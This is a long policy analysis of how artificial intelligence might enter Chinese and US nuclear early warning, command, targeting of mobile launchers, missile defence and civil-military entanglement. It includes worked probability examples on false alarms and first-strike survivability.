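At the assessment stage, staff have to work out how many missiles are coming, from where, and whether the data could have an innocent explanation. AI could compare data from different sources much faster than people can. According to a Jamestown Foundation analysis, China's move towards launch on warning gives it more reason to use AI for this. That is a sensible inference about motive, but no public contract or test shows that China has used AI this way.

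Chinese authors have discussed using AI in early warning and nuclear command. One paper that Su and Yuan translate describes three ways to join AI to nuclear weapons: analysing intelligence to recognise an attack faster, improving command-and-control systems, and building launchers with more autonomy. Yuan's *China and AI-Military Integration* covers much the same range of Chinese interests. Discussion of these possibilities does not establish that China has a programme to pursue them. Saalman points out that Chinese academic work on the subject draws on Western writing, and Su and Yuan found two PLA analysts following a 2019 article by James Johnson in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*. Western readers who treat such papers as evidence of Chinese plans may partly be reading ideas that came from Western writing.

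If leaders accept that an attack is real, planners have to tell them which missiles are likely to survive and what they could hit. AI could recalculate the options as damage reports come in. The nearest Chinese evidence comes from wargames. Researchers in the Strategic Support Force connected an experimental military AI to two commercial language models, Baidu's Ernie Bot and iFlytek's Spark, to teach it about unpredictable human opponents. A team at the PLA's Information Engineering University has also reportedly run simulations meant to assist commanders. Both projects are research on general command, and their application to nuclear planning is an inference.

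There is no public evidence that China uses AI to authorise a nuclear launch, or plans to, and Xi has affirmed that humans should control that decision. AI could still influence it indirectly, because software may have discarded some signals and summarised the rest before anyone asks Xi for an order.

The order then has to get through jamming, cyberattacks and broken cables. AI could look for a frequency or route that still works. The Star's *‘New form of war’* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a team led by Li Fukai of the China Academy of Electronics and Information Technology argued that AI could make military radars and communications faster and more resilient. The team's paper is about electronic warfare in general. Kania suggested in 2019 that the PLA might use AI and other new technologies in nuclear command, including for secure communications, but was describing early signs and possibilities.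 The use of AI in nuclear communications links is still an inference.

At the launch stage, AI might guide a missile or help it evade interceptors. Saalman's executive summary lists the DF-26 and hypersonic glide vehicles among the systems in which China has integrated AI-related functions. The detailed discussion is more tentative, with references to AI's "potential to enhance" guidance and to what AI "would" add to the DF-26. These uses are inferred, as is the autonomous launcher in the paper that Su and Yuan translate. That launcher would be the most alarming application if it could fire after losing contact with Beijing.

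Several commercial suppliers appear in Saalman's survey, mostly through CSET's records of contracts from 2020.

| Supplier | Military customer | Product | Nearest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing Uxsino Software | Strategic Support Force | Software to analyse geospatial data | Sensing |
| Hunan Gaozhi Technology | Academy of Military Sciences | "Intelligent satellite simulation software" | Sensing |
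| Nanjing Glaucus-Tech | Strategic Support Force | Multilingual text processing | Assessment |
| 4Paradigm | Army | Not specified; the company advertises a machine-learning platform for decision-making | Planning |
| DataExa | PLA, unit not named | Known for a wargame simulator, AlphaWar | Planning |
| EverSec | Strategic Support Force | Platform for detecting cyber threats | Transmission |

No public record connects any of these products to nuclear forces. The Strategic Support Force contracts come closest, because that service ran the warning radars. But it was also responsible for space, cyber and electronic warfare, and the products look better suited to those jobs. EverSec's contract was for an "early warning" platform, but the warnings were of cyberattacks, not missiles.

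### What the United States says it does

In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human "in the loop" at every step critical to "informing and executing" a presidential decision on nuclear use. "Informing" means the promise covers assessment as well as launch. The promise doesn't rule out using AI for either, since an officer who approves a computer's summary is also in the loop.

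General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". He also said it needed more data scientists and spoke of opportunities to "bridge the gap" towards adopting AI in nuclear systems, which suggests that much of the work still lay ahead. The Trump administration issued no posture review in 2025. Saalman reports that, as of February 2026, it had neither repeated the 2022 promise in a new review nor explicitly withdrawn it.

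China has published nothing comparable about the stages before the decision, and neither government says which programs its warning officers actually use.

### What an alarm is worth

Suppose a warning system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.1% of days, or roughly once every three years. The chance that an alarm is real depends on both these rates and the prior probability, which is how likely an attack was that day before the alarm sounded.

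If the prior probability of an attack on a given day is 1 in 10,000, a million such days would include 100 attacks, of which the system would detect 99. It would also produce about 1,000 false alarms. An alarm would therefore mean about a 9% chance of attack (99 of roughly 1,100 alarms).

If a crisis over Taiwan raised the prior probability of an attack to 1 in 100, a million such days would include 10,000 attacks. The system would detect 9,900 of them and give 990 false alarms, so the chance that the same alarm signals a real attack would be about 91%.

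Under Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, an alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.99 ÷ 0.001, or 990, in both cases. The probability of an attack after an alarm rose from 9% to 91% because the leaders already thought an attack was more likely. The 91% figure is right if their fear is well founded, but if they have misread the other side and the true prior is still 1 in 10,000, they will treat a probable malfunction as a 91% likely attack, and nothing on the screen will show them the mistake.

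| Situation | Prior chance of attack that day | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% of days | 9% |
| Crisis | 1 in 100 | 0.1% of days | 91% |
| Ordinary day, better sensor | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% of days | 50% |
| Crisis, more false alarms | 1 in 100 | 1% of days | 50% |

These numbers are invented, and the real priors are unknowable. Even 1 in 10,000 is probably far too high for an ordinary day, since it adds up to almost 4% a year. With a prior of 1 in 1,000,000, only about 1 alarm in 1,000 would be real.

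The last row may be the most realistic description of a crisis. Jamming, cyberattacks and conventional missile launches would make the data harder to interpret, so false alarms could become more common when leaders were most inclined to believe them.

A second sensor helps greatly if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. If two systems this good both reported an attack on an ordinary day, the chance that it was real would be 99%, up from 9% with one system. However, requiring both to agree would mean detecting only about 98% of attacks. Independence is also easy to lose. If one AI program interprets both the satellite and the radar data, or if engineers trained two programs on the same simulated attacks, a single flaw could cause the same mistake in both, and leaders would think they had two independent confirmations when they had only one.

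### Automation bias and missing data

An officer is unlikely to work through Bayes' theorem when missiles appear to be on the way. If tired, the officer may hear that the system is 99% accurate and wrongly conclude that the attack is 99% certain. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and stop looking for evidence against it, makes this mistake more likely. It can also lead people to overlook a real threat because the machine has not flagged it.

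The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that using AI across the nuclear enterprise may create false confidence in the information leaders receive. This makes it less reassuring that a human will always make the final decision. A president or party chairman can refuse to fire, but will find it hard to justify refusing if all the reports agree and come from the same software.

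In September 1983 the Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he firmly believed that a real first strike would involve more than five missiles. He was right. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the satellites' launch detectors.

The PLA may be poorly placed to encourage officers to question an alarm. *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, a study from the American think tank NBR, says that if corruption persists in the PLA's senior ranks, its leaders could turn to AI-enabled command to bypass disloyal officers. This is speculative, but a leader who relied on software because he distrusted his officers would be sidelining the people best able to tell him that an alarm looked wrong.

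Some Chinese experts worry that people will trust AI too little rather than too much. Lu Chuanying, formerly head of a research centre on cyberspace governance, has argued that opaque AI in nuclear control systems would make people doubt its decisions in an emergency. If enough of China's missiles can survive an attack, it can doubt a real warning, wait for proof and still retaliate. The less confident its leaders are that the missiles would survive, the more pressure they will feel to act on the warning.

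The shortage of real data also makes it hard to know how far to trust a warning system. Engineers can train software to recognise launches from missile tests and space rockets, but they have to guess how an enemy would mount a nuclear attack. NBR lists the lack of trustworthy data sets as a significant obstacle to AI-enabled command in the PLA.

Testing has the same problem, because nobody can verify a 99% detection rate against attacks that have never happened. Engineers can measure the false-alarm rate, but only slowly. To be 95% confident that false alarms occur on fewer than 0.1% of days, they would need about 3,000 days without one, or more than eight years. A major software update would arguably restart the count.

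Saalman cites research finding that the public texts language models learn from contain more about how conflicts escalate than about how leaders calm them down. A model that drafted options for a nuclear command post could reflect that imbalance.

### The Chinese case for better sensing

Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng took an optimistic view of AI in a 2018 report for Tsinghua University's Centre for International Security and Strategy. They wrote that nuclear-armed states distrust each other and struggle to guess each other's intentions, and that more efficient reconnaissance could give leaders more credible information. Zhang Dongdong of Dalian Maritime University argued in 2022 that AI could make early warning more reliable and so reduce misjudgement. Zhang also thought it could strengthen arms control agreements by making reviews of nuclear arsenals more efficient.

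The false-alarm example gives this argument some support. Cutting the false-alarm rate by a factor of ten would mean one false alarm about every 27 years instead of every three. Better reconnaissance could also correct Chinese leaders' prior estimate of the chance of an attack. If they could see during a crisis that American bombers were still on the ground and submarines still in port, they would have less reason to treat an alarm as a real attack. Better sensors surely make a country safer if it has already decided to launch on warning.

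It is unclear whether China is safer with launch on warning and good sensors than it was with neither, because a government without a warning system cannot start a war over a false warning. If launch on warning is workable only with AI, then AI adds that risk. But the Jamestown Foundation analysis implies that China is adopting the posture anyway, in which case AI may reduce a risk Beijing has already accepted. This seems closer to the truth, since the silos, satellites and radars do not depend on AI.

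Chinese experts disagree about the balance of benefits and risks. In April 2025, Zhang Gaosheng, a researcher at the China Institute of International Studies, described several ways in which AI in nuclear command could increase the risk of escalation. Chen and Zhu also warned in the same 2018 report that American AI might track China's mobile missile launchers, and that fear of losing those launchers could push leaders towards striking first.

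## Whether China's missiles could survive and get through

Chen and Zhu worried in 2018 that American AI might track China's mobile missile launchers, and this worry has since become much more common in Chinese writing. For a New York Times article of 23 November 2026, Chris Buckley reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese civilian and military studies. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Buckley found researchers warning that AI could help US forces detect, track and strike China's nuclear missiles faster. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told Buckley that Beijing thinks AI makes it much harder for its missiles to survive. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University wrote to Buckley that the risks weigh heavily in Beijing.

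The review is good evidence of what Chinese researchers fear, but weaker evidence of what Chinese leaders believe. Noude (2026) points out in *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* that the review contains no official statement from Beijing and does not show that AI can already locate Chinese missiles. Some of the fear may have come from American writing. Government Executive's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) described a RAND working group that thought faster intelligence analysis could convince countries their nuclear forces were exposed. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) examined the growing ability of major powers to destroy moving launchers.

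Since before AI became prominent, Chinese experts have feared that "non-nuclear strategic weapons" (非核战略武器), such as precise conventional missiles, could destroy nuclear forces. The Jamestown Foundation quotes Chinese scholars making this argument in 2018 and 2019. AI makes the fear worse because it could help find the mobile launchers that these missiles would need to hit. Ding and Jiang (2025), in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击*, argue that American military AI could encourage pre-emptive nuclear strikes and set off an arms race. They want China to strengthen its own AI-enabled forces while promoting international rules.

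### The 90-second claim

According to Buckley's review, two researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences wrote that the United States could cut its nuclear decision-making from the usual 15 to 30 minutes to "90 seconds or less". In Noude's fuller version, they attribute this to "AI and other technologies". They described it as a possibility, but the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan has since written about the shorter decision time as though it were already happening.

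Neither Stanciuc nor Noude reports a test or calculation behind the 90-second figure. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* reports that American officials want AI to speed up nuclear decisions, which supports the direction of the claim but not the number. The nearest real example is a conventional AI-aided mission that took just over 10 minutes, about seven times as long as 90 seconds, according to Akita (2026) in *How AI speeds "kill chain" in US attacks on Iran*.

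It is also unclear which decision the researchers meant. A long-range missile takes roughly fifteen to thirty minutes to arrive, so that range may be the time available to a president to respond to an attack. AI could leave the president more of that time to think by shortening the staff work of assessing the attack and preparing options. Ninety seconds is believable for some of that data processing, but there is no public evidence that the whole decision could be made that quickly.

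A president planning a first strike has no such deadline and could deliberate for days, but would still need to act quickly at the end, because a launcher may drive away soon after a satellite finds it.

### Finding a launcher

In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Today there are far more sensors, and AI can help search their output.

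A hunt for launchers might begin with a classifier that searches satellite photographs for vehicles of the right size and shape. Radar satellites can see at night and through cloud, and software can compare successive radar images to find what has moved. Other receivers pick up radio signals. Sensor fusion combines these clues to check whether they point to the same object. *AI and ISR*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that this kind of matching used to take weeks. It also suggests that a moderate number of radar satellites could watch most of the likely deployment areas almost continuously.

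Combining sensors matters because launchers are rare. Suppose software checks a million large vehicles, of which 100 are launchers. If it recognises 95% of the launchers and wrongly flags one ordinary vehicle in 1,000, it will report 95 launchers and about 1,000 false alarms. If a second sensor is equally accurate and its errors are unrelated to the first's, keeping only the vehicles that both flag leaves about 90 launchers and one false alarm. A good decoy undermines this method because its designers will have tried to fool both sensors.

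The searcher also has to look often. A launcher moving at 40 km/h can travel 20 kilometres in half an hour, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 1,257 square kilometres. In five minutes it can travel only 3.3 kilometres, so the circle covers about 35 square kilometres. Looking every five minutes instead of every half hour therefore shrinks each search area 36-fold. Launchers mostly keep to roads, which makes the true areas smaller, but they can also hide in tunnels.

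If one nuclear warhead destroys any launcher within three kilometres, an attacker would need at least 45 warheads to cover the larger circle. Doing that for each of China's roughly 130 truck-mounted intercontinental missiles would take more than 5,800 warheads, which is more than the entire US stockpile. With the smaller circle, two warheads per launcher might be enough.

Commercial satellites do not yet photograph targets nearly often enough to track mobile missile launchers. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) reports that 21 SkySat satellites run by the American company Planet could photograph a given target six times a day on average. A launcher could travel 160 kilometres in the average four hours between photographs. Planet planned to increase the rate to 30 times a day, or every 48 minutes. If the number of visits rises in proportion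 to the number of satellites, photographing a target every five minutes would take about 1,000 SkySats.

That is a large but plausible number. SkySats cost less than $5 million each to build, and SpaceX had more than 5,800 working Starlink communication satellites in April 2024. The larger difficulty is that a satellite can photograph only part of the country on each pass. A thousand satellites could check a launcher's last known position every five minutes, but they could not photograph all of China that often in the same detail. Planet's smaller Dove satellites photograph the whole Earth every day, but at four-metre resolution, so a launcher would be about five pixels long.

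The attacker also has to allow for the weapon's flight time. Suppose a missile takes 15 minutes to arrive and cannot change its target on the way. If the decision to fire takes 30 minutes, the launcher has 45 minutes to move and could be anywhere in an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. Even if the 90-second claim were true, a decision 20 times as fast would shrink that area only about sevenfold, to about 380 square kilometres, and covering it would still take at least 14 of the warheads in the example. To do much better, the attacker would need a weapon that can follow a moving target, or would have to hit the launcher while it is parked.

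### Why a disarming strike remains hard

Suppose the United States solves these problems and has a 99% chance of destroying any given Chinese launcher. If China has 100 launchers and the outcomes are independent, the chance that none survives is 0.99 to the 100th power, or about 37%. To have a 90% chance of destroying all of them, the United States would need a 99.9% chance of destroying each one.

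Missile defence would improve the attacker's odds by stopping some of the missiles that survive the strike. If each launcher carries one warhead, the chance that nothing gets through is (1 − s × p)^N, where N is the number of launchers and, as before, s is a launcher's chance of surviving the strike and p is a warhead's chance of getting past the defences.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Share of surviving warheads intercepted | Chance that none of 100 gets through |
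|---|---|---|
| 95% | None | 0.6% |
| 99% | None | 37% |
| 99% | Half | 61% |
| 99% | 80% | 82% |
| 99.9% | None | 90% |

The table shows why China could fear a defence that would be ineffective against its whole arsenal. After a very successful first strike on its forces, the interceptors might have to stop only one or two warheads.

These numbers depend heavily on the assumption that each launcher's survival is independent of the others'. Suppose instead that there is a 98% chance that American tracking works perfectly and a 2% chance that China has found a way to fool it, in which case 50 of the 100 launchers survive to fire back. Each launcher still has a 99% chance of being destroyed, and the average number of survivors is still one, but the chance of destroying all of them rises from 37% to 98%.

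AI makes this kind of correlation more likely because one program may interpret the images of every launcher. That program could expose the whole force at once if it works, or miss all of it if China learns to deceive it. An American president could not reliably know the odds, since nobody can test such a system against a real enemy's nuclear force in wartime. Interceptors may also fail together if the same decoy fools all of them.

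China also creates a correlated risk by storing most of its warheads away from its missiles. An attack on a few storage sites, or on the roads and railways that connect them to the launch units, could leave many launchers intact but without warheads. This makes a surprise attack more dangerous than one during a crisis, when China would probably already have distributed its warheads.

A real disarming strike would also have to hit silos and submarines at almost the same time as the trucks, because the first explosions would warn the rest of the force.

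### How much survival is enough

*The New Era of Counterforce*, a 2017 paper by the American scholars Lieber and Press, argued that technology was making nuclear arsenals much harder to protect, because more accurate weapons threatened silos and better sensors threatened forces that relied on hiding. It concluded that the United States should improve its ability to destroy enemy nuclear forces and avoid reducing its arsenal.

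Wu Riqiang, a scholar at Renmin University in Beijing, agrees that China's ability to retaliate has been doubtful, but inferred that China's standard for effective deterrence was very low, since it had lived with this doubt for decades. *Living with Uncertainty* (Wu 2020) modelled nuclear exchanges with the Soviet Union in 1984 and with the United States in 2000 and 2010, and found Chinese retaliation "far from assured" in all three cases.

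*Certainty of Uncertainty*, an earlier article by Wu, calls the underlying idea first-strike uncertainty. China can deter a first strike as long as its enemy cannot be confident of destroying every missile, even if China itself is not sure it can retaliate. In the example with a 99% chance of destroying each launcher, there would still be a 63% chance that at least one survived. Few presidents would accept that risk to an American city unless they were convinced that China was about to fire anyway.

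Wu's account also helps explain why China accepted such a vulnerable force. According to the Belfer Center's *Merits of Uncertainty*, a summary of one of Wu's seminars, China put political control ahead of survivability and relied partly on the taboo against using nuclear weapons. Storing warheads separately from missiles fits this description, since it tightens control over them but makes them less useful in an emergency.

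The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much doubt about a first strike's success is enough to deter one, and less about whether weapons can be hidden. Wu's position seems stronger for a surprise attack in peacetime, because the gains would have to be enormous to justify even a small risk of losing a city. Lieber and Press's argument is more persuasive late in a crisis. If American leaders came to believe that China would launch a nuclear attack whatever they did, they might strike first to reduce the damage, even if they expected some Chinese missiles to survive.

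Neither study settles how survivable China's force is today, because Wu's modeling stops at 2010 and Lieber and Press wrote before China built its silo fields. In 2024, Fetter and Sankaran found that small satellites and machine learning could expose launchers and submarines. They also found that new technology could improve deception, and that large constellations of small satellites could make a country's warning and communications harder to destroy.

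In *Assessing China-U.S. Inadvertent Nuclear Escalation*, Wu (2021) argued that a conventional war was very unlikely to turn nuclear by accident, partly because China's forces were survivable. This argument is compatible with the finding that retaliation was never assured, provided Chinese leaders need only a modest chance of retaliation to feel safe. It would be undermined if Beijing came to believe, rightly or wrongly, that AI had reduced that chance almost to zero.

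American governments have avoided saying clearly whether they accept that China can retaliate. Glaser and Fetter (2016) quote Chinese experts who thought this ambiguity meant "something must be seriously wrong in the relationship".

### Silos, submarines and decoys

China has responded by increasing the number of targets the United States would have to destroy. Assigning two warheads to each of the 320 new silos would take 640 warheads, more than a third of the roughly 1,800 that the United States has deployed. The attacker would have to target empty silos too, unless it could tell which ones were empty. AI adds little to finding silos, which are visible in ordinary satellite pictures, but it could help identify signs of which ones hold missiles.

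China's silo-based missiles would survive an accurate attack only if China made the silos very strong or launched the missiles before the attacking warheads arrived. Chen and Zhu's 2018 report recommends the first option, citing stronger silos as an example of how a country could offset the threat from AI.

China is also developing its mobile forces. In 2025 it paraded the DF-61, a new truck-mounted intercontinental missile, according to Defense-Aerospace's *China’s New Missiles, Drones and Carrier Aircraft Test U.S. Intelligence Capacity* (2025). In July 2026 it test-launched a long-range missile from a submarine.

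Submarines are much harder to find than trucks because seawater blocks light and radar, leaving sound as the main clue. AI could help pick out a submarine's machinery from the noise of ships, waves and animals, and combine faint signals from many listening devices, but only if the submarine's sound reaches those devices. Better detection would be particularly bad for China's Type 094 submarines, which are already noisy.

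The PLA therefore has a reason to attack the listening devices. Military Times reports that a US naval scholar found that Chinese experts see several vulnerabilities in the American undersea sensor network and that the PLA wants to target it.

A submarine must also be armed, not just hidden, to be useful. Some US officials have told Kristensen and colleagues that Chinese submarines carry nuclear warheads on patrol, but nobody has confirmed this. Given his purges of senior officers, Xi seems unlikely to hand over warheads to their crews in normal times.

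Deception may be the cheapest way for China to protect its launchers. If it added 400 convincing decoys to 100 real launchers, an attacker would have to find and destroy 500 vehicles. Chen and Zhu suggested using generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network creates fakes while another tries to detect them, so the fakes gradually improve. China could use this method to design camouflage that misleads American classifiers, though it would have to guess how those classifiers work. This use is inferred, since there is no public evidence that the Rocket Force has done it.

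### Getting past American defences

In January 2025 President Trump ordered work on the missile shield now called Golden Dome. Its most ambitious part would be interceptors in orbit that hit missiles soon after launch, while their engines are still burning. A missile is easy to see at that stage and has not yet released its warheads or decoys. But the engines burn for only a few minutes, so an interceptor must already be nearby.

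That requirement makes the system very large, because satellites in low orbit move constantly and most of them are over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment. If 2% of the interceptors were within reach of a Chinese silo field, stopping 100 missiles launched together would take 5,000 interceptors in orbit, even if none missed, and stopping 320 would take 16,000. For each silo China added, the United States would have to launch 50 more interceptors.

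These invented numbers are similar in scale to published estimates. In *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) calculated that a useful constellation would need between several thousand and tens of thousands of interceptors, depending on the threat. The initial cost would be tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, and the United States would have to keep replacing satellites as they fell out of orbit. They also found that effective countermeasures were "within easy reach" of China and Russia.

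The case against relying on Golden Dome to stop a full Chinese attack is strong. It is less reassuring to Chinese planners, who have to consider how the shield would perform against the missiles left after an American first strike. Those few missiles would probably launch at different times and from scattered places, so they could not overwhelm the interceptors overhead. China might also expect the system to improve. Deaile, in *Missile Defense Reimagined*, thinks Golden Dome may offer limited protection against smaller nuclear states, and a badly damaged Chinese force could resemble one of theirs.

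China has several ways to get missiles past defences without AI. It can build more warheads, or add decoys that are hard to tell apart from warheads in space. It can also use hypersonic glide vehicles, which fly through the upper atmosphere, too low for some interceptors to reach. In August 2021 China tested one that first travelled through low orbit, a route that could let such a weapon approach the United States from a direction with fewer radars.

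AI might make glide vehicles harder to stop. A glide vehicle loses speed and range with each turn, and software trained on millions of simulated interceptions could learn when a turn is worth that loss. The software would have to run on a small computer in extreme heat, with poor information about where the interceptors were. It would also have to work the first time against defences that its designers had never seen in action.

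| Possible Chinese use of AI | Public evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Helping ballistic and hypersonic missiles evade defences | Chinese studies in Buckley's review | Researched |
| Coordinating several hypersonic vehicles in flight | Technical papers that Saalman cites | Researched |
| Steering the DF-ZF and other glide vehicles already in service | Their suitability for AI | Inferred |
| Helping the DF-26 recognise moving ships | The missile's need for precision | Inferred |
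| Choosing a nuclear missile's response to defences in flight | General potential of AI | Inferred |

None of these uses is documented in a nuclear weapon. Some of the hardware, including the DF-26 and the DF-ZF, can carry conventional warheads, so AI research on it may be unrelated to nuclear missions. Saalman also found that China's submarine-launched missiles do not feature in Chinese discussions of AI.

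### Chinese sensors and American forces

The United States faces a similar problem. According to Fetter and Sankaran, China launched more than 400 satellites in about two years as part of an effort to use them for military surveillance and targeting. Some of China's most capable observation satellites are commercial.

These satellites include Jilin-1, which uses AI to recognise small objects. Taijing-4 03 uses radar, so it can work at night and through cloud. It is thought to belong to a group of five satellites with AI processors for identifying targets quickly. Processing images in orbit saves time because the satellite can send down a ship's position instead of a large image that someone on the ground would have to search.

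Saalman reports that a Chinese satellite with AI tracked the aircraft carrier USS *Harry S. Truman* in May 2022, and that details emerged in May 2024 of the satellite Taijing-4 03 photographing Naval Station Norfolk in Virginia. The evidence for both is weak, because the article Saalman cites for the carrier dates from April 2022, before either event. Both claims are still plausible, because a carrier is more than 300 metres long and stands out against the sea, and Norfolk has been in the same place for over a century. Both tasks are far easier than following a camouflaged truck through the mountains, and neither would reveal where America's nuclear missile submarines are.

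The Taipei Times reported that Landship, a Norinco supplier, says its target-recognition software runs on Huawei chips. This suggests that American chips are not essential for this work.

US forces in the Pacific already have reason to worry about Chinese surveillance. The Army and Marine Corps have formed new units with truck-mounted conventional missiles, and *Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance in the Pacific* (Wermeling, 2026) describes the launchers' ability to survive as "in question". Like China's Rocket Force, American planners have to keep mobile launchers from being found, but on islands with far fewer places to hide them.

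The US nuclear force is much less exposed because many of its warheads are on quiet submarines in very large areas of ocean. Americans who worry about these submarines are mostly concerned about the future. Fetter and Sankaran write that new technology might eventually make it possible to track submarines, among other forces, and they do not exempt American ones.

China is developing underwater drones that could help. In 2020 the PLA Navy gave an ocean-mapping contract to StarTest Marine, which also sells a drone with side-scanning sonar. CSET researchers thought such a drone could detect an enemy's undersea forces in a crisis. Chinese engineers are also working on much larger underwater drones, and some analysts think China plans to station them at narrow passages as part of an "Underwater Great Wall".

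The open ocean is much harder to search. A sonar drone scanning a strip 400 metres wide at 10 km/h would cover four square kilometres an hour. At that rate, 1,000 drones would need more than three months to search 10 million square kilometres once, and the submarines would be moving the whole time. China would do better to wait outside American submarine bases and try to follow each boat as it left, though its drones would then be close to the US coast, where the US Navy is best placed to find them.

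## When civilian, conventional and nuclear systems cannot be told apart

Military-civil fusion could make a crisis more dangerous even if AI never helped anyone find a missile or a submarine. The argument for this has four steps:

1. The PLA can use China's civilian AI, satellites, data centres and networks.
2. Outsiders cannot see which of them serve nuclear missions.
3. Military planners therefore assume the worst.
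4. In a crisis, this assumption lengthens the list of targets, and a limited attack on one of them looks like an attack on China's nuclear deterrent.

There is good evidence that the PLA has access to civilian technology, since it buys AI from private companies and rents computing time from a commercial provider. The other steps concern how people behave when they cannot tell what a system is for. Strategists have studied that problem for decades, though mostly as it applies to weapons.

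### What entanglement means

Entanglement is the sharing of sensors, networks, bases or missiles between nuclear and non-nuclear missions. A 2017 Carnegie Endowment volume also uses the word for the threat that non-nuclear weapons pose to nuclear forces and their command systems. Until then, almost everyone debating the danger had been American, so the volume included Chinese and Russian views.

James Acton, a physicist at Carnegie, gave the best-known account in *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018). He concentrated on sensors and communications that serve both kinds of mission. An American early-warning satellite, for example, can report a nuclear attack, but it can also help defend a base against conventional missiles. China would have a strong reason to attack such a satellite in a conventional war. If it did, it would also damage America's ability to see a nuclear attack coming. Acton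 (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, calls this an "incidental attack". It could lead to escalation in three ways:

- Crisis instability: the victim fears that it is about to lose its nuclear forces, and feels pressure to use them first.
- Misinterpreted warning: the victim thinks the enemy is blinding it in preparation for a nuclear strike.
- The damage-limitation window: the victim had planned to destroy some of the enemy's nuclear weapons if the war turned nuclear. It fears that it will soon lose the sensors it needs for this, so it acts early.

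The damage-limitation window applies mainly to the United States, which openly plans for damage-limitation operations. Acton does not believe these operations would work against China, but he thinks American leaders might still be reluctant to give up the option in a major war, partly because they might not know how ineffective it would be.

The victim of a cyber intrusion may also mistake spying for sabotage, because an intruder who has broken into a warning system to copy data could often use the same access to disable it.

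All of this could happen between two armed forces that had never bought anything from a private company.

### A missile with two kinds of warhead

China's DF-26 missile can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. China had 18 launchers for it in 2018 and now has about 300. Arms Control Wonk's *China’s DF-26* discusses a Chinese slogan for the missile, "change the warhead, not the missile", which implies that crews could swap warheads in the field. According to The Washington Times, the US Defense Intelligence Agency says the DF-26 is China's only nuclear-capable system with a swappable warhead. Kristensen and colleagues suspect that swapping is harder than it sounds, because a nuclear mission needs special hardware, software and personnel.

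If the United States attacked DF-26 launchers to protect its bases on Guam, it might unintentionally destroy nuclear weapons. The Diplomat (2020) argued that hitting any DF-26 launcher would amount to an attack on China's nuclear forces, since any of them could have a role in retaliation. Likewise, if China prepared to fire conventional DF-26s at Guam, American officers might think a nuclear attack was coming.

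Suppose each of the roughly 100 nuclear warheads for the DF-26 belongs to a different launcher, and the United States destroys ten DF-26 launchers at random. The chance of missing all the nuclear ones is less than 2%, and the strike would destroy three or four of them on average. That is about half of one percent of China's nuclear arsenal, and the DF-26 cannot reach the continental United States, so China could still retaliate against American cities as well as before. China's leaders would see the strike as an attempt to disarm China only if they believed many more strikes were coming.

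The United States would also have some idea of which launchers were nuclear. Acton (2020), in *Is It a Nuke?*, found that China appeared to keep nuclear and conventional missiles in separate brigades. Only one pair of brigades seemed close enough together for different versions of the same missile to mix in the field. This is less reassuring now that China has many more DF-26s. The 646 Brigade at Korla reportedly has both nuclear and conventional missions, the first confirmed case of a Chinese brigade with both.

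It is unclear whether Beijing wants the ambiguity. Cheng cites the scholar David Logan, who suggests that American analysts tend to see entanglement as intentional, while their Chinese counterparts often do not. The Chinese scholars Li Bin and Tong Zhao, whom Acton quotes, think Beijing did not set out to entangle its forces but "is now discovering that such entanglement is potentially useful", and is therefore reluctant to separate them.

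The DF-26 is the clearest Chinese example of entanglement, but it has very little to do with military-civil fusion. It is a purpose-built weapon operated by the Rocket Force, and it would be just as ambiguous if China had no private technology companies.

### Satellites and data centres

A commercial imaging satellite is closer to what worries critics of fusion, because it can photograph both crops and American air bases. In June 2026 a Chinese satellite company under US sanctions published pictures of the headquarters of Nvidia and Apple, calling the pictures "routine satellite news" (Zhang Tong, *Chinese satellite company releases images of Nvidia, Apple HQs*, 2026).

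Iran obtained images of US bases from Chinese sources before a strike that killed three American servicemen, according to The Jerusalem Post's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Hindustan Times' *Chinese satellite intel helped Iran target US bases, track Hormuz ships* (2026) reports that Chinese data also improved Iran's ability to follow ships through the Strait of Hormuz. Supplying a foreign army is not military-civil fusion, and "Chinese sources" could mean a company or the state. But in a war with China, American commanders would have an obvious reason to jam or destroy satellites that could supply such images and data.

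Losing commercial satellite images could be dangerous even if the satellites had no nuclear mission. If Chinese leaders were relying on the images for reassurance that no nuclear attack was coming, they would lose that reassurance when the images stopped arriving. This is an inference, since nobody outside China knows what its leaders would look at in a crisis.

A data centre is even harder to interpret than a DF-26. Satellite images can show its size, power supply and cooling equipment, but not which programs it runs, and its customers can move their work to another building within hours. An observer might see a warhead transporter drive up to a DF-26 launcher, but would see no equivalent sign that a data centre had started to work for the PLA.

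On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a drone that landed near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it, according to Amazon (Fortune, 2026). The attacks interrupted banking and payments (Kahn, 2026). Georgia Tech calls this the first time a country has deliberately targeted commercial data centres in wartime, though it is less clear that Iran meant to hit the one in Bahrain. Iranian state media said the aim in Bahrain was to identify how such centres support enemy military and intelligence activities.

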